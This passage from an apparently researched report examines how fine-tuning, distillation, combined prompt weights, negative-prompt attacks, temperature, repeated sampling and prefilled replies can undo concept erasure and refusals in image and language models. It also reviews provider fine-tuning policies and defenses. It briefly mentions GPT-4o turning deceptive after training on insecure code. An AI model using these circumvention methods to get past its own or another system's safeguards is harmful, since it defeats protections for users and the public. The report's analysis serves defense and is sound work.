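Here *L* is the training error on pictures of the concept, and φ is whatever the user trains, such as an adapter or an embedding. The inner problem simulates a user who trains φ as well as possible, and the outer problem changes the model so that even this user gets poor results. To save computation, IMMA takes a single training step for the inner problem and changes only the cross-attention layers. When Zheng and Yeh dropped the inner problem and maximized the error directly, the model produced poor pictures even when personalized with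 a different concept.

IMMA was tested on ten objects that ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a separate model immunized for each. Before further training, a classifier recognized the erased object in 1.3 percent of pictures. Brief adapter training raised the rate to 45.5 percent without immunization, but only to 2.2 percent with it. Immunization also made the models worse at generating the nine other objects, whose recognition rate fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent. The drop was largest for the model immunized against garbage trucks, from 63.8 to 25.5 percent, while the model immunized against churches fell only from 82.3 to 70.0 percent.

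The benefit is harder to judge for art styles. Immunization reduced the pictures' similarity to the artist's style by 15 to 40 percent on one automatic measure but by only 1 to 9 percent on another. But all 30 participants in a user study judged the pictures from the model without immunization to be closer to the style.

The result also depends on how the user adapts the model. For ten personal objects, immunization reduced the generated images' similarity to the object by an average of 37 percent with textual inversion, but by 12 percent with fine-tuning on a few pictures tied to a rare word. After that kind of fine-tuning, the immunized model reproduced a chair and a lighthouse better than the ordinary model did.

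Zheng and Yeh conclude that users can still personalize an immunized model with things other than the target. Their evidence is a score that compares how much immunization changed pictures of the target with how much it changed pictures of other objects. A positive score means only that the pictures of other objects changed less, so they may still have changed a good deal.

The ResAlign researchers later adapted IMMA to erase sexual content. The share of unsafe pictures was 7.5 percent after fine-tuning on collection A and 13.2 percent after fine-tuning on collection B. These rates were lower than those for ESD and AdvUnlearn but higher than those for ResAlign. IMMA was designed to prevent deliberate relearning of single concepts, so the test didn't quite match its purpose. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) extends immunization to several concepts,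 which a real developer would need.

### Why harmless concepts suffer too

Any resistance to learning can spread, because a model draws different things with the same weights. Suppose *g*(new) is the gradient of the error for a harmless concept that a user wants to teach, and *g*(erased) is the gradient for the erased one. A small training step of size η on the harmless pictures changes the error for the erased concept by about

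−η *g*(new) · *g*(erased)

If the dot product is positive, learning the new concept also brings back some of the old one. A defense can block the part of the step that the two concepts share, but this also slows learning of the new concept. Suppose a model has two weights, *g*(new) is (3, 4), and the erased concept depends only on the second weight. A full step reduces the error on the new concept by about 25η. If the defense freezes the second weight, the gradient becomes (3, 0) and the error falls by only about 9η, so the model learns about a third as fast. The defense would not slow learning of a new concept that depended only on the first weight.

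Aladawi and colleagues' defense hardens a model against further training after a concept has been erased. It blocks the gradient updates most likely to restore the concept's visual features, whatever data the user trains on. It can be added to any erasure method.

The damage to harmless concepts seems to vary a lot with the method's design. IMMA badly weakened the model's ability to draw unrelated objects, while ResAlign had little effect on general quality or personalization. One likely reason is that ResAlign's objective contains a term for preserving harmless predictions and IMMA's does not. The comparison is loose, since the IMMA figures measure how well a model draws things it already knew and the ResAlign figures include learning new ones. The tests, which used a dog and some cartoon characters, also don't cover the hardest case for any of these methods, which would be a harmless subject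 close to the erased one, such as medical illustration in a model from which nudity has been erased.

Part of the damage comes from the choice of erasure target rather than from making the erasure durable. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that ESD loses useful structure because it steers toward the prediction for an empty prompt, so erasing "nudity" also disturbs "person". They instead train on matched pairs of unsafe and safe images, such as the same scene with the person nude and clothed. Their method had an FID of 16.9 (lower is better), compared with 18.7 for ESD, and a detected nudity rate of 2.7 percent, compared with 8.0 percent. They tested resistance with adversarial prompts rather than fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the erasure would survive further training.

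### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer who removes the unwanted pictures before training has nothing to erase. The objective is the usual one, applied to the dataset *D* without the unwanted part *C*:

minimize the average of ‖ε − ε(θ)‖² over *D* \ *C*

Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *HOSE* (2026), which proposes a new erasure method, classes this kind of filtering as a surface-level patch because users can get around it by fine-tuning. That criticism is fair when users want to restore the missing concept, since they can supply the pictures themselves. It seems wrong when the concern is that users will restore a concept by accident. Fine-tuning on trucks can revive a concept of cars that lies dormant in a model, but a model that never saw a car has much less to revive.

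It is unclear how much durability this adds in practice. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 was treated with ResAlign and then given adapters trained on the two harmless collections, 3.1 and 7.8 percent of its pictures were unsafe. Those rates are no better than those for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data had not gone through the same filter. This is only weak evidence, because the erasure may have hidden any difference between the starting models. Filters also miss some pictures, and a model can combine harmless things it has learned into something its developers tried to exclude.

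Kim and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to remove a concept by retraining a model with billions of parameters from scratch. The approach therefore suits developers who are about to train a new model and already know what to leave out, but it can't address complaints that arrive after release.

### Erasure that someone can reverse

Not everyone wants erasure to be permanent. In their paper on CeFlune, Li and colleagues suggest that future methods should allow for changed requirements.

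CeFlune shows that a method can resist attacks on the input and still fail under further training. Five such attacks had an average success rate of 24 percent against CeFlune, the lowest of the methods compared, versus 30 percent against AdvUnlearn and 53 percent against ESD. Yet a short round of adapter training completely restored Van Gogh's style. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference from AdvUnlearn. To erase parachutes, CeFlune changed about 1 percent of the model's weights, and AdvUnlearn changed even fewer.

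A developer who keeps a copy of the original weights can always go back to them, which weakens the argument for reversible erasure. Reversibility mainly helps a company that has built a product on the erased model and doesn't want to repeat that work.

A provider that hosts an image model can use the method from *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), which puts the model's safety training in a separate LoRA adapter, detaches the adapter during the customer's fine-tuning and reattaches it afterward. Fine-tuning then can't weaken the adapter. If requirements change, the provider can remove it to reverse the erasure, but the customer can't as long as the weights stay on the provider's servers. The adapter was trained for the model as it was before customization, so the provider would still need to test the adapter with the customized model.

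### Models that draw in a few steps

Many companies now release fast versions of their image models. They make them through few-step distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce in one to four steps what its "teacher" generates in dozens. The student often has the same size and design as the teacher, but its weights have been trained further, and concept erasure may not survive that training.

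*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) examined distillation, which trains a student model to generate images in fewer steps than its teacher, in the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families. The students often produced more unsafe images than their teachers, and reducing the number of steps consistently raised the rate of unsafe images. Ziv and Sharif then tried erasing a concept from the teacher before distillation, erasing it from the finished student, and transferring an erasure from teacher to student. All three methods left the student with weaker erasure than a full-step model had.

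Ziv and Sharif found that the weight updates for speed and for erasure are mostly perpendicular rather than opposed, and they offer other explanations. Students are more brittle, so a slight change to their weights or to the noisy picture can drastically change the next step. Distillation also distorts the difference between the predictions with and without the concept, which ESD uses to decide which way to push. If that difference is (1, 0) in the teacher and (1.2, 1.6) in the student, it has doubled in length and turned 53 degrees, so reversing it pushes the student mostly in a direction unrelated to the concept.

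Their own method, DICE, erases the concept after distillation and adapts ESD to the student. It compares the edited student's harmless output with that of the unedited student, not with the target used to train ordinary models. It also computes the erasure on noisy pictures of the form

*z* = (1 − σ)*x* + σε

where *x* is a clean picture of the concept drawn by the student, ε is noise and σ is the share of noise. This follows the way distillation constructs its training examples. On FLUX Schnell, a public few-step model, DICE reduced the rate of unsafe pictures to 4.6 percent, while the earlier methods they tried left it at 16.1 percent or more.

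The earlier methods in the main comparison were ESD, UCE and EraseAnything, which was designed for newer transformer models. None of them simulates later training as ResAlign does, so durable methods such as ResAlign might fare better under distillation. But ResAlign prepares a model for short rounds of fine-tuning that keep it close to its starting weights, and distillation can change a model much more.

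## Can prompt weights and sampling settings undo safety training?

A user can sometimes bring back an erased concept or get past a refusal without any training, by changing prompt weights, negative prompts or sampling settings. These changes can only draw on what the model has already learned, but that includes some of what erasure and safety training leave in place.

### How guidance weights a prompt

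At each denoising step, the sampler combines the noise prediction with the prompt, *e*ₚ, and the one without it, *e*ᵤ:

*e* = *e*ᵤ + *w*(*e*ₚ − *e*ᵤ)

The weight *w* is the guidance scale. Suppose one value in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45.

The standard way to apply a negative prompt is to replace *e*ᵤ with that prompt's prediction, *e*ₙ. If *e*ₙ is 0.4, the result is 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.15. The predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt are close here, so guidance amplifies only the small difference between them.

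Some interfaces accept several prompts at once, each with its own weight, and add up their effects:

*e* = *e*ᵤ + Σ *wⱼ*(*eⱼ* − *e*ᵤ)

With *e*ᵤ still at 0.2, a prompt that predicts 0.5 and has a weight of 5 adds 1.5. A second prompt that predicts 0.3 and has a weight of −2 subtracts 0.2, so the result is 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.5. Artists use these weights to adjust one quality of a picture at a time. For example, adding "fast" to a prompt for a car produces a sports car, and subtracting it produces a bulkier car.

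### Combined prompts and erased concepts

Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, showed that combinations of prompts can also restore erased concepts. They reason that erasure is local. If *g*\*(*c*) is the original model's guidance for a concept *c*, meaning the change that the prompt makes to the prediction, they describe the erased model's guidance as a mixture:

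*g*(*c*) = λ(*c*)*y* + [1 − λ(*c*)]*g*\*(*c*)

Here *y* is the replacement the developer chose, and λ measures how completely it replaces the original guidance. Erasure pushes λ toward 1 for the concept's own name. Petsiuk and Saenko assume that λ falls exponentially as prompts get further from that name in meaning. If λ is 0.95 for the name but 0.1 for a distant prompt, the distant prompt keeps 90 percent of its original guidance. Because guidance from several prompts adds up, a user may be able to find prompts that together come close to the effect of the erased concept.

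The proofs hold only as the distance between concepts approaches infinity, and they require guidance to add up exactly. Real prompts satisfy neither condition, so the experiments are better evidence. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with objects and well-known characters erased by ESD, UCE or Ablating Concepts, and with nudity erased by ESD, UCE or Selective Amnesia. Their attacks needed only an interface that accepts several prompts with positive or negative weights, a feature that two commercial image services documented at the time. The attacks did not require access to the model's weights or an automated search.

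To measure whether erased objects and characters returned, Petsiuk and Saenko scored how well each picture matched the concept's name, then set thresholds based on the original model's scores. At the 50th percentile, for example, half of the original model's pictures pass. At every threshold, combined prompts raised the share of the erased models' pictures that passed. The effect was strongest for Ablating Concepts with its recommended amount of training, and weaker when the researchers doubled that training. ESD and UCE suppressed the concepts more thoroughly, but combined prompts still raised their rates many times over, in some cases producing several pictures of a concept that had not appeared before. Because these rates started near zero, they can still be low after a large relative increase, which makes this weaker evidence against ESD and UCE than it sounds.

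Some erased models produced nudity more often under attack than the original model had. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested the original model only on the ordinary prompts, not the added ones. But it does show that the erased models could still generate nudity well, which is consistent with the recoveries by textual inversion and further training.

A developer could respond by erasing a wider region around the concept, but that makes the model worse at drawing related concepts. After ESD erased R2-D2, the model often failed to draw C-3PO too, and its pictures had less detail. Ablating Concepts did the least damage but was the easiest to bypass.

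### Negative prompts as a defense

A provider can use the same arithmetic for protection by adding a hidden negative prompt to every request. This needs no training, and the provider can change the list of unwanted concepts at any time. The protection fails if users can edit the negative prompt or reverse its sign. Petsiuk and Saenko left Safe Latent Diffusion, an erasure method based on negative guidance, out of their tests because anyone with the access they assumed could switch it off.

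Even a negative prompt that users can't change has a weakness. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls it guidance collapse. An attacker may find a prompt that never mentions the unwanted concept but makes the model predict nearly the same noise as the negative prompt does. If the attack prompt's prediction is 0.41 and the negative prompt's is 0.40, the standard formula gives 0.40 + 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.475. That is close to the negative prompt's own prediction, so the sampler starts to draw the concept it was supposed to avoid. The researchers found that the two predictions were within a fixed small distance of each other 39 percent of the time for attack prompts and 10 percent for harmless ones.

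They propose starting from the prediction without any prompt instead:

*e* = *e*ᵤ + *w*(*e*ₚ − *e*ₙ)

In the example, this gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.275, which is close to what the model would draw with no instructions. When the two predictions are already similar, the method, TraSCE, also adjusts the developing picture to bring them even closer, so that the attacker's prompt has little influence. The table shows how often a detector found the unwanted content in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

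| Test prompts | No defense | Standard negative prompt | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary risky prompts | 17.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Nudity, attack A | 93.7% | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Nudity, attack B | 95.7% | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| Nudity, attack C | 98.7% | 24.0% | 4.0% |
| Nudity, attack D | 69.7% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| Violence, attack A | 99.6% | 94.8% | 50.0% |

A standard negative prompt thus protects poorly against users who try to get around it, though it is adequate against others. It did almost nothing against the attack that sought violent images. Violence is harder than nudity to describe in a few words. It is also harder to detect, and Jain and colleagues treat the figures for violence as only indicative. Changing the weights can protect better. None of the four attacks that sought nudity succeeded against AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against such attacks. ESD did much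 better than a negative prompt against attack B but about the same against attack A.

TraSCE's results probably overstate its protection somewhat, because the attack prompts came from existing collections and were not designed to defeat it. It had little effect on general image quality, but when the researchers suppressed one kind of object, a classifier's recognition rate for the others fell from 78.2 to 55.8 percent. Stronger negative guidance blocks more attacks but reduces image quality. The medium, strong and maximum versions of Safe Latent Diffusion allowed 91.6, 61.1 and 42.1 percent of attack A's prompts to succeed. Their FID scores, where lower is better, were 21.2, 24.4 and 28.8, compared with 16.7 for the unprotected model.

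### Temperature and repeated attempts

In a language model, a temperature of *T* changes each token's probability *p* to

*p*^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, with a refusal (99 percent) or with compliance (1 percent). At a temperature of 2, the chance of compliance rises to about 9 percent. At 0.5 it falls to about 0.01 percent. One unlikely draw at the start can be enough to lose the refusal.

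Two related settings, top-k and top-p, limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p keeps just enough to reach a chosen total probability. Low values make refusals more reliable when a refusal is already the most likely opening, but less reliable when another opening is slightly more likely.

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They reported that changing the sampling settings could make several open-weight chat models, including Llama 2, all now outdated, give harmful answers to requests they refused by default. They tried many settings on each request and kept the most harmful answer, so their result describes what a persistent user could get, not how the models usually behaved at any one setting.

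Repeating a request can also work without changing any settings. In the example above, a user who tries 100 times at the normal temperature has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one compliant opening. Ten tries at a temperature of 2 give about the same chance, 61 percent. Fixing the temperature therefore slows this kind of attack, but a provider also has to notice when someone keeps sending the same refused request.

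For newer models, the amount of reasoning may matter more than sampling randomness. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic describes about fifty rounds of open-ended investigation by automated auditors. The model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when its reasoning was turned off or its effort was set to "low", possibly because a model that reasons before answering has more chances to recognize a disguised request. Anthropic gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

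### Writing the start of the reply

Some services have let users write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended this for controlling the format of an answer or keeping the model in character. For example, a developer who wanted JSON output could supply the opening bracket.

Shallow safety training is weak because it mainly makes harmful openings unlikely. This control lets a user supply the opening instead of waiting for the model to sample one by chance, so it is potentially much stronger than temperature. Its strength in practice depends on whether the developer has trained the model to return to refusing partway through an answer.

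### What Anthropic has withdrawn, and its reasons

Anthropic stopped accepting user-written openings with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *Prompting best practices* attributes the change to better instruction following, which has made most uses of the feature unnecessary. The guide gives no safety reason, but it mentions that customers had used openings to get around unnecessary refusals, and the same openings could presumably get around necessary refusals too.

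The change affected safety, whatever its motive. Customers can still insert a complete earlier reply into the conversation, but the system card describes a partly written reply as a more powerful technique. When Anthropic's auditors used a partly written reply to get bad behavior from Opus 4.6, the grader was instructed that this was not an opportunity for real-world misuse, because customers no longer had the feature.

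Anthropic has also gradually withdrawn sampling settings. It told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a custom temperature or a custom top-p value, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejected non-default values for temperature, top-p or top-k. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did the same, and in August the company removed the three settings from its Python software for developers. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms the restriction for Opus 5. Neither document gives a reason for it, so these changes are not evidence that Anthropic considers temperature dangerous.

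The rules on reasoning also suggest that protecting refusals was not Anthropic's main aim. Opus 5 let customers turn reasoning off at low, medium or high effort, but not at the two highest levels, even though tests of Opus 4.6 had linked both low effort and turning reasoning off to more harmful compliance. With Opus 5.5, customers can no longer turn reasoning off, but they can still choose low effort, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

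Anthropic does cite misuse as the reason for one other restriction, but the concern is copying the model, not weakening its refusals. Some newer models limit changes to earlier parts of a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. Anthropic says people use such edits for illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission.

### How far these controls reach

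Training can add knowledge that a model never had and remove refusals from every later conversation, but prompt weights and sampling settings do neither. A user who gets a harmful answer with an unusual setting has to use that setting again to get another, and the provider can remove the setting for all users at once.

But providers can't check these controls in some of the ways they can check fine-tuning. A fine-tuning service can screen a dataset and test the customized copy before anyone uses it. Prompt weights involve no dataset or customized copy, and a user can try a new combination every few seconds. Limits on these settings also help only in hosted services, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any settings.

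A hosted service could limit the range of each setting. This makes sense for temperature, where the danger comes partly from extreme values. It works less well for combined prompts because their effects add up. Four prompts with a maximum weight of 5 each can together apply a weight of 20. Petsiuk and Saenko gave all their prompts the same strength, in line with each model's usual settings, so a cap on individual weights might not have stopped them. Limiting the number of prompts, or allowing negative weights only for approved terms, would address their method more directly, but either would also take useful control away from artists.

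Fixed presets are easier to test than free-text prompts with continuous weights. If a service offers five effort levels, its developers can send the same 1,000 harmful requests at each level and compare the answers. If low effort weakens refusals, they can train the model further at that level or withdraw the level. Nobody can test every combination of several free-text prompts and continuous weights. An image service could instead offer presets such as "subtle" and "strong" for a single prompt.

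For the combinations that remain, the provider has to check the finished output. Checking prompts individually may miss the problem because each can look harmless alone. A classifier that examines the image doesn't depend on how the user produced it. Petsiuk and Saenko recommend such filters for models with erased concepts when the stakes are high. Opus 5.5 likewise combines a short list of effort levels with separate safety classifiers.

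## What have companies offered, restricted and withdrawn?

Customers of the largest AI companies have fewer ways to retrain a model than they had two years ago. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning API, and the only public service for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude has ended. Goodfire deprecated its steering API in February 2026. Google still fine-tunes Gemini models for its customers, and Thinking Machines Lab trains open-weight models for them through a service called Tinker.

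| Provider | Models customers could train | New training jobs in December 2026 | Where the customized model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, earlier GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 | OpenAI's servers |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | None since March 10, 2026 | Amazon's servers, until September 10, 2026 |
| Google | Some Gemini models, and open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 | Google Cloud customers | Google's servers, for Gemini |
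| Thinking Machines Lab | Open-weight models, with LoRA adapters | Open to the public | Anywhere, because customers can download the adapter |

### OpenAI's fine-tuning API

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. Later that year OpenAI extended the offer to GPT‑4o, a stronger model, and to every developer on a paid plan (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). OpenAI kept the weights of the fine-tuned models and let customers use them only through its API, although it had told customers that the models would remain entirely under their control.

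After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this test, including hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed, so the customer can change the data and train again. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of models blocked, so outsiders can't judge how strict the test is. OpenAI also monitors how customers use the finished models and advises them to run their own safety tests.

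A test like this can catch accidental loss of safety training but is less reliable against malicious customers. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, the standard test missed most of the malicious fine-tuning jobs, though OpenAI's test may do better or worse. The 13 categories don't include deception, one of the ways GPT-4o misbehaved after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code.

OpenAI is closing fine-tuning to new jobs in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

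Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the fine-tuning deadline can use the result for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer, as it sometimes does for retired models. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna.

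OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. This was a change from a 2025 report for businesses, in which OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning as the "tailored option".

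The quoted email doesn't mention safety. The order of the cutoffs also fits the reasons OpenAI gave, because it depended on how recently an organization had used the service, not on what it had trained. One consultant quoted by Sawers calls fine-tuning expensive, slow and "risky", but doesn't say that the risk concerns harmful output. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one customer guessed that the reason was a shortage of computing power.

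The closure affects safety whatever the motive. Companies that switch from fine-tuning to prompts no longer change the model's weights, so they can't weaken its refusals that way. The risk returns if a company moves to an open-weight model and fine-tunes that instead, and the company may be the only one testing the result. Sawers notes that LoRA and similar methods remain available for such models. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, argues that developers had already split into a few specialists who train models more than ever and a majority who rely on prompts and other software around the model. If Voss is right, accidental loss of safety training should become less common overall but remain a problem for the specialists.

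### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic's offer was much narrower. From July 2024, customers could apply to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its generation, through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models on Amazon's cloud (AWS). Fine-tuning became generally available that November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock made a private copy of the model for each customer and trained it on up to 10,000 examples. Customers then had to buy dedicated capacity to use their copy, which ran inside Bedrock.

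Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) says the company's fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. The announcement doesn't describe the technique or give any safety measurements, so the claim deserves little weight. It does report that Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, which included spotting insults, threats and explicit content, and that its accuracy rose from 81.5 to 99.6 percent.

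A simple filter might also reject a harmless dataset for training a moderation model, because the dataset has to contain abusive comments. A provider would have to read the answers as well as the comments to see that the customer was teaching the model to label abuse, not write it.

According to Anthropic's current *Service Specific Terms*, the company normally has no technical access to customers' inputs or outputs on Bedrock, which leaves any monitoring to AWS. The exception is "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs Anthropic may keep and review for safety, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. This applies even if Anthropic had earlier agreed not to keep a customer's data.

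The fine-tuning offer has now ended. AWS doesn't allow new fine-tuning jobs on models it has classed as "legacy". According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku entered that state on March 10, 2026, in the Oregon region, the only one where customers could fine-tune it. AWS removed the model from that region on September 10. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Haiku, and Sawers wrote in May that Anthropic's managed fine-tuning was still available, but the dated lifecycle entries are more reliable here.

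AWS gives no safety reason for this. Haiku was an old model at the end of its life, and no newer Claude model has replaced it on the list. Anthropic's terms still state that it "may offer" fine-tuning, which allows for a new service but isn't evidence of one.

AWS has also closed the Llama models on its list to new jobs. It removed some of them in July 2026 and classed the rest as legacy at the end of September, which leaves only Amazon's own models open. This affects safety less than the end of the Claude offer, because anyone can still download Llama and train it elsewhere.

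### Google and the age of tunable models

Google still lets customers fine-tune Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a process similar to OpenAI's, in which customers prepare a dataset and submit a job. They can also request an automatic evaluation of the tuned model, a feature still in preview. Because the evaluation is optional, it can't by itself stop a customer from deploying a model with weakened refusals.

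An earlier Google Cloud list of models that customers could fine-tune included five, from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't add newer models immediately. In a forum post from before June 2026, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who ran a commercial service on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro was looking for a replacement. Google planned to shut that model down on June 17, and the customer couldn't yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model. A single post is weak evidence of Google's policy, which may have changed since.

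All three companies have mostly let customers retrain only models that were smaller or older than the best ones available. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning covers nothing newer than the GPT-4.1 family, and Anthropic publicly offered fine-tuning only for Haiku. This limits the harm a model can do once it has lost its refusals, whether or not the companies intended it to. It also means that honest customers had to accept a less capable model if they wanted to customize it, which probably made prompting a newer model more attractive.

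Google also offers fine-tuning for open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lets customers either change all the weights or train a LoRA adapter. Because the original weights are public, any screening by Google would apply only to people who choose to use its service.

### Tinker and its use policy

Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a fine-tuning service, as a private beta in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes how customers write their own training programs from a few basic operations while the company supplies and manages the computers. Customers can use supervised examples, preferences or reinforcement learning, and Tinker trains LoRA adapters on models as large as Qwen-235B. The first users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford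 and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

This freedom is valuable for research, including research on how refusals fail, but it gives Thinking Machines less control than OpenAI has. Customers choose the reward in reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a harmful reward can weaken refusals more than supervised training does. Customers can also download the adapters they train. OpenAI can block a model on its own servers, but Thinking Machines can't test or withdraw an adapter after it is downloaded, so it then relies largely on its contract with the customer.

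Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated on July 15, 2026, applies to anyone who downloads or uses the company's models, including modified versions. It bans many uses, including helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties, attacking power grids, producing sexual content about minors and making realistic intimate pictures of real people without their explicit consent. Customers who build a product on a model are responsible for their users' compliance. They must also tell those users about any serious risks they know of.

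The policy's rule about safeguards is less clear. It forbids people to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" built into the models, but the same sentence also refers to conduct and content that the policy prohibits. The most natural reading is that removing safeguards breaks the rule only if it is done for a banned use. On that reading, a researcher could remove a model's refusals in order to study them, and a company whose model lost them by accident would not be in breach. A stricter reading would ban deliberate removal for any purpose.

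The policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer but doesn't explain how the company would discover a violation. It mentions no screening of training data or testing of finished adapters. A business with a reputation to protect may well take such a contract seriously, but it would probably do little to deter someone who intends to commit a crime, since that person has already accepted a much larger legal risk.

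### Downloadable models of real people

The clearest evidence of misuse outside the laboratory comes from image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute analyzed the public information attached to models on two popular sharing platforms. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022.

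Ninety-six percent of the models targeted women. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models showed signs that their makers intended them to be used to make intimate images without consent. Many were LoRA adapters, and the base models included Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux.

The totals amount to an average of about 430 downloads per model, though a few popular models may account for much of that. They don't show how many people were involved, because one person can download hundreds of models and another can download one and never use it. They also don't show how many pictures people made or how many of those were sexual, and they leave out every model that its maker kept private or shared elsewhere. The study is therefore strong evidence that such models were easy to get and in demand, but weaker evidence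 of how much harm they caused.

Most of these adapters probably didn't have to undo any concept erasure. An adapter can teach a model a face that wasn't in its training data, and a developer can't erase every private person in advance. Erasing nudity from the base model might have made sexual images harder to produce, but only if the erasure survived adapter training, and several erasure methods did badly when tested for this.

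The platforms had more direct control, since they could refuse to host the files. The platform that hosted most of the models had allowed depictions of real people unless they were sexual. In May 2025 it banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness. It mainly cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Payment companies had also been pressing it to change its rules.

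The ban made the models harder to find on the site where most people looked for them, but it couldn't delete the copies users already had. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another large platform. Removing a model from one site is still worthwhile because casual users may not search further.

### Experiments on commercial services

Most of the public evidence on language models comes from researchers, some of whom experimented on commercial products. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial API to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and Betley and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-4o. These experiments show that a paying customer could have done the same at the time, but not that anyone did so to cause harm. The steering experiments are further from ordinary use because researchers ran nearly all of them on their own copies of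 open-weight models.

Reports that someone misused a chatbot don't show that customization was to blame, because people can misuse a model with prompts alone. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published in October 2026, refers to the discovery that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. That misuse is serious, but to blame customization for it, an investigator would need to know which version of the model people used and whether the original would have refused the same requests.

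Few people outside the providers could find out how often customization undoes safety training in practice. When OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model, it notifies the customer. A company whose chatbot loses some of its refusals by accident may never notice, and has little reason to announce it if it does. Someone who fine-tunes or steers an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any provider. The small number of public cases involving language models is therefore poor evidence of how common the problem is, as are the high success rates in experiments.

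## Which protections remain when refusals can be undone?

Several protections still work after customization has removed a model's refusals. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Companies that host a model can check its inputs and outputs with separate software and restrict who uses it. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also test what the model can do with its refusals removed.

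### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering a subject out of a language model's pretraining data keeps knowledge of that subject out of the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid working with dangerous information, they used a public test of related but harmless facts.

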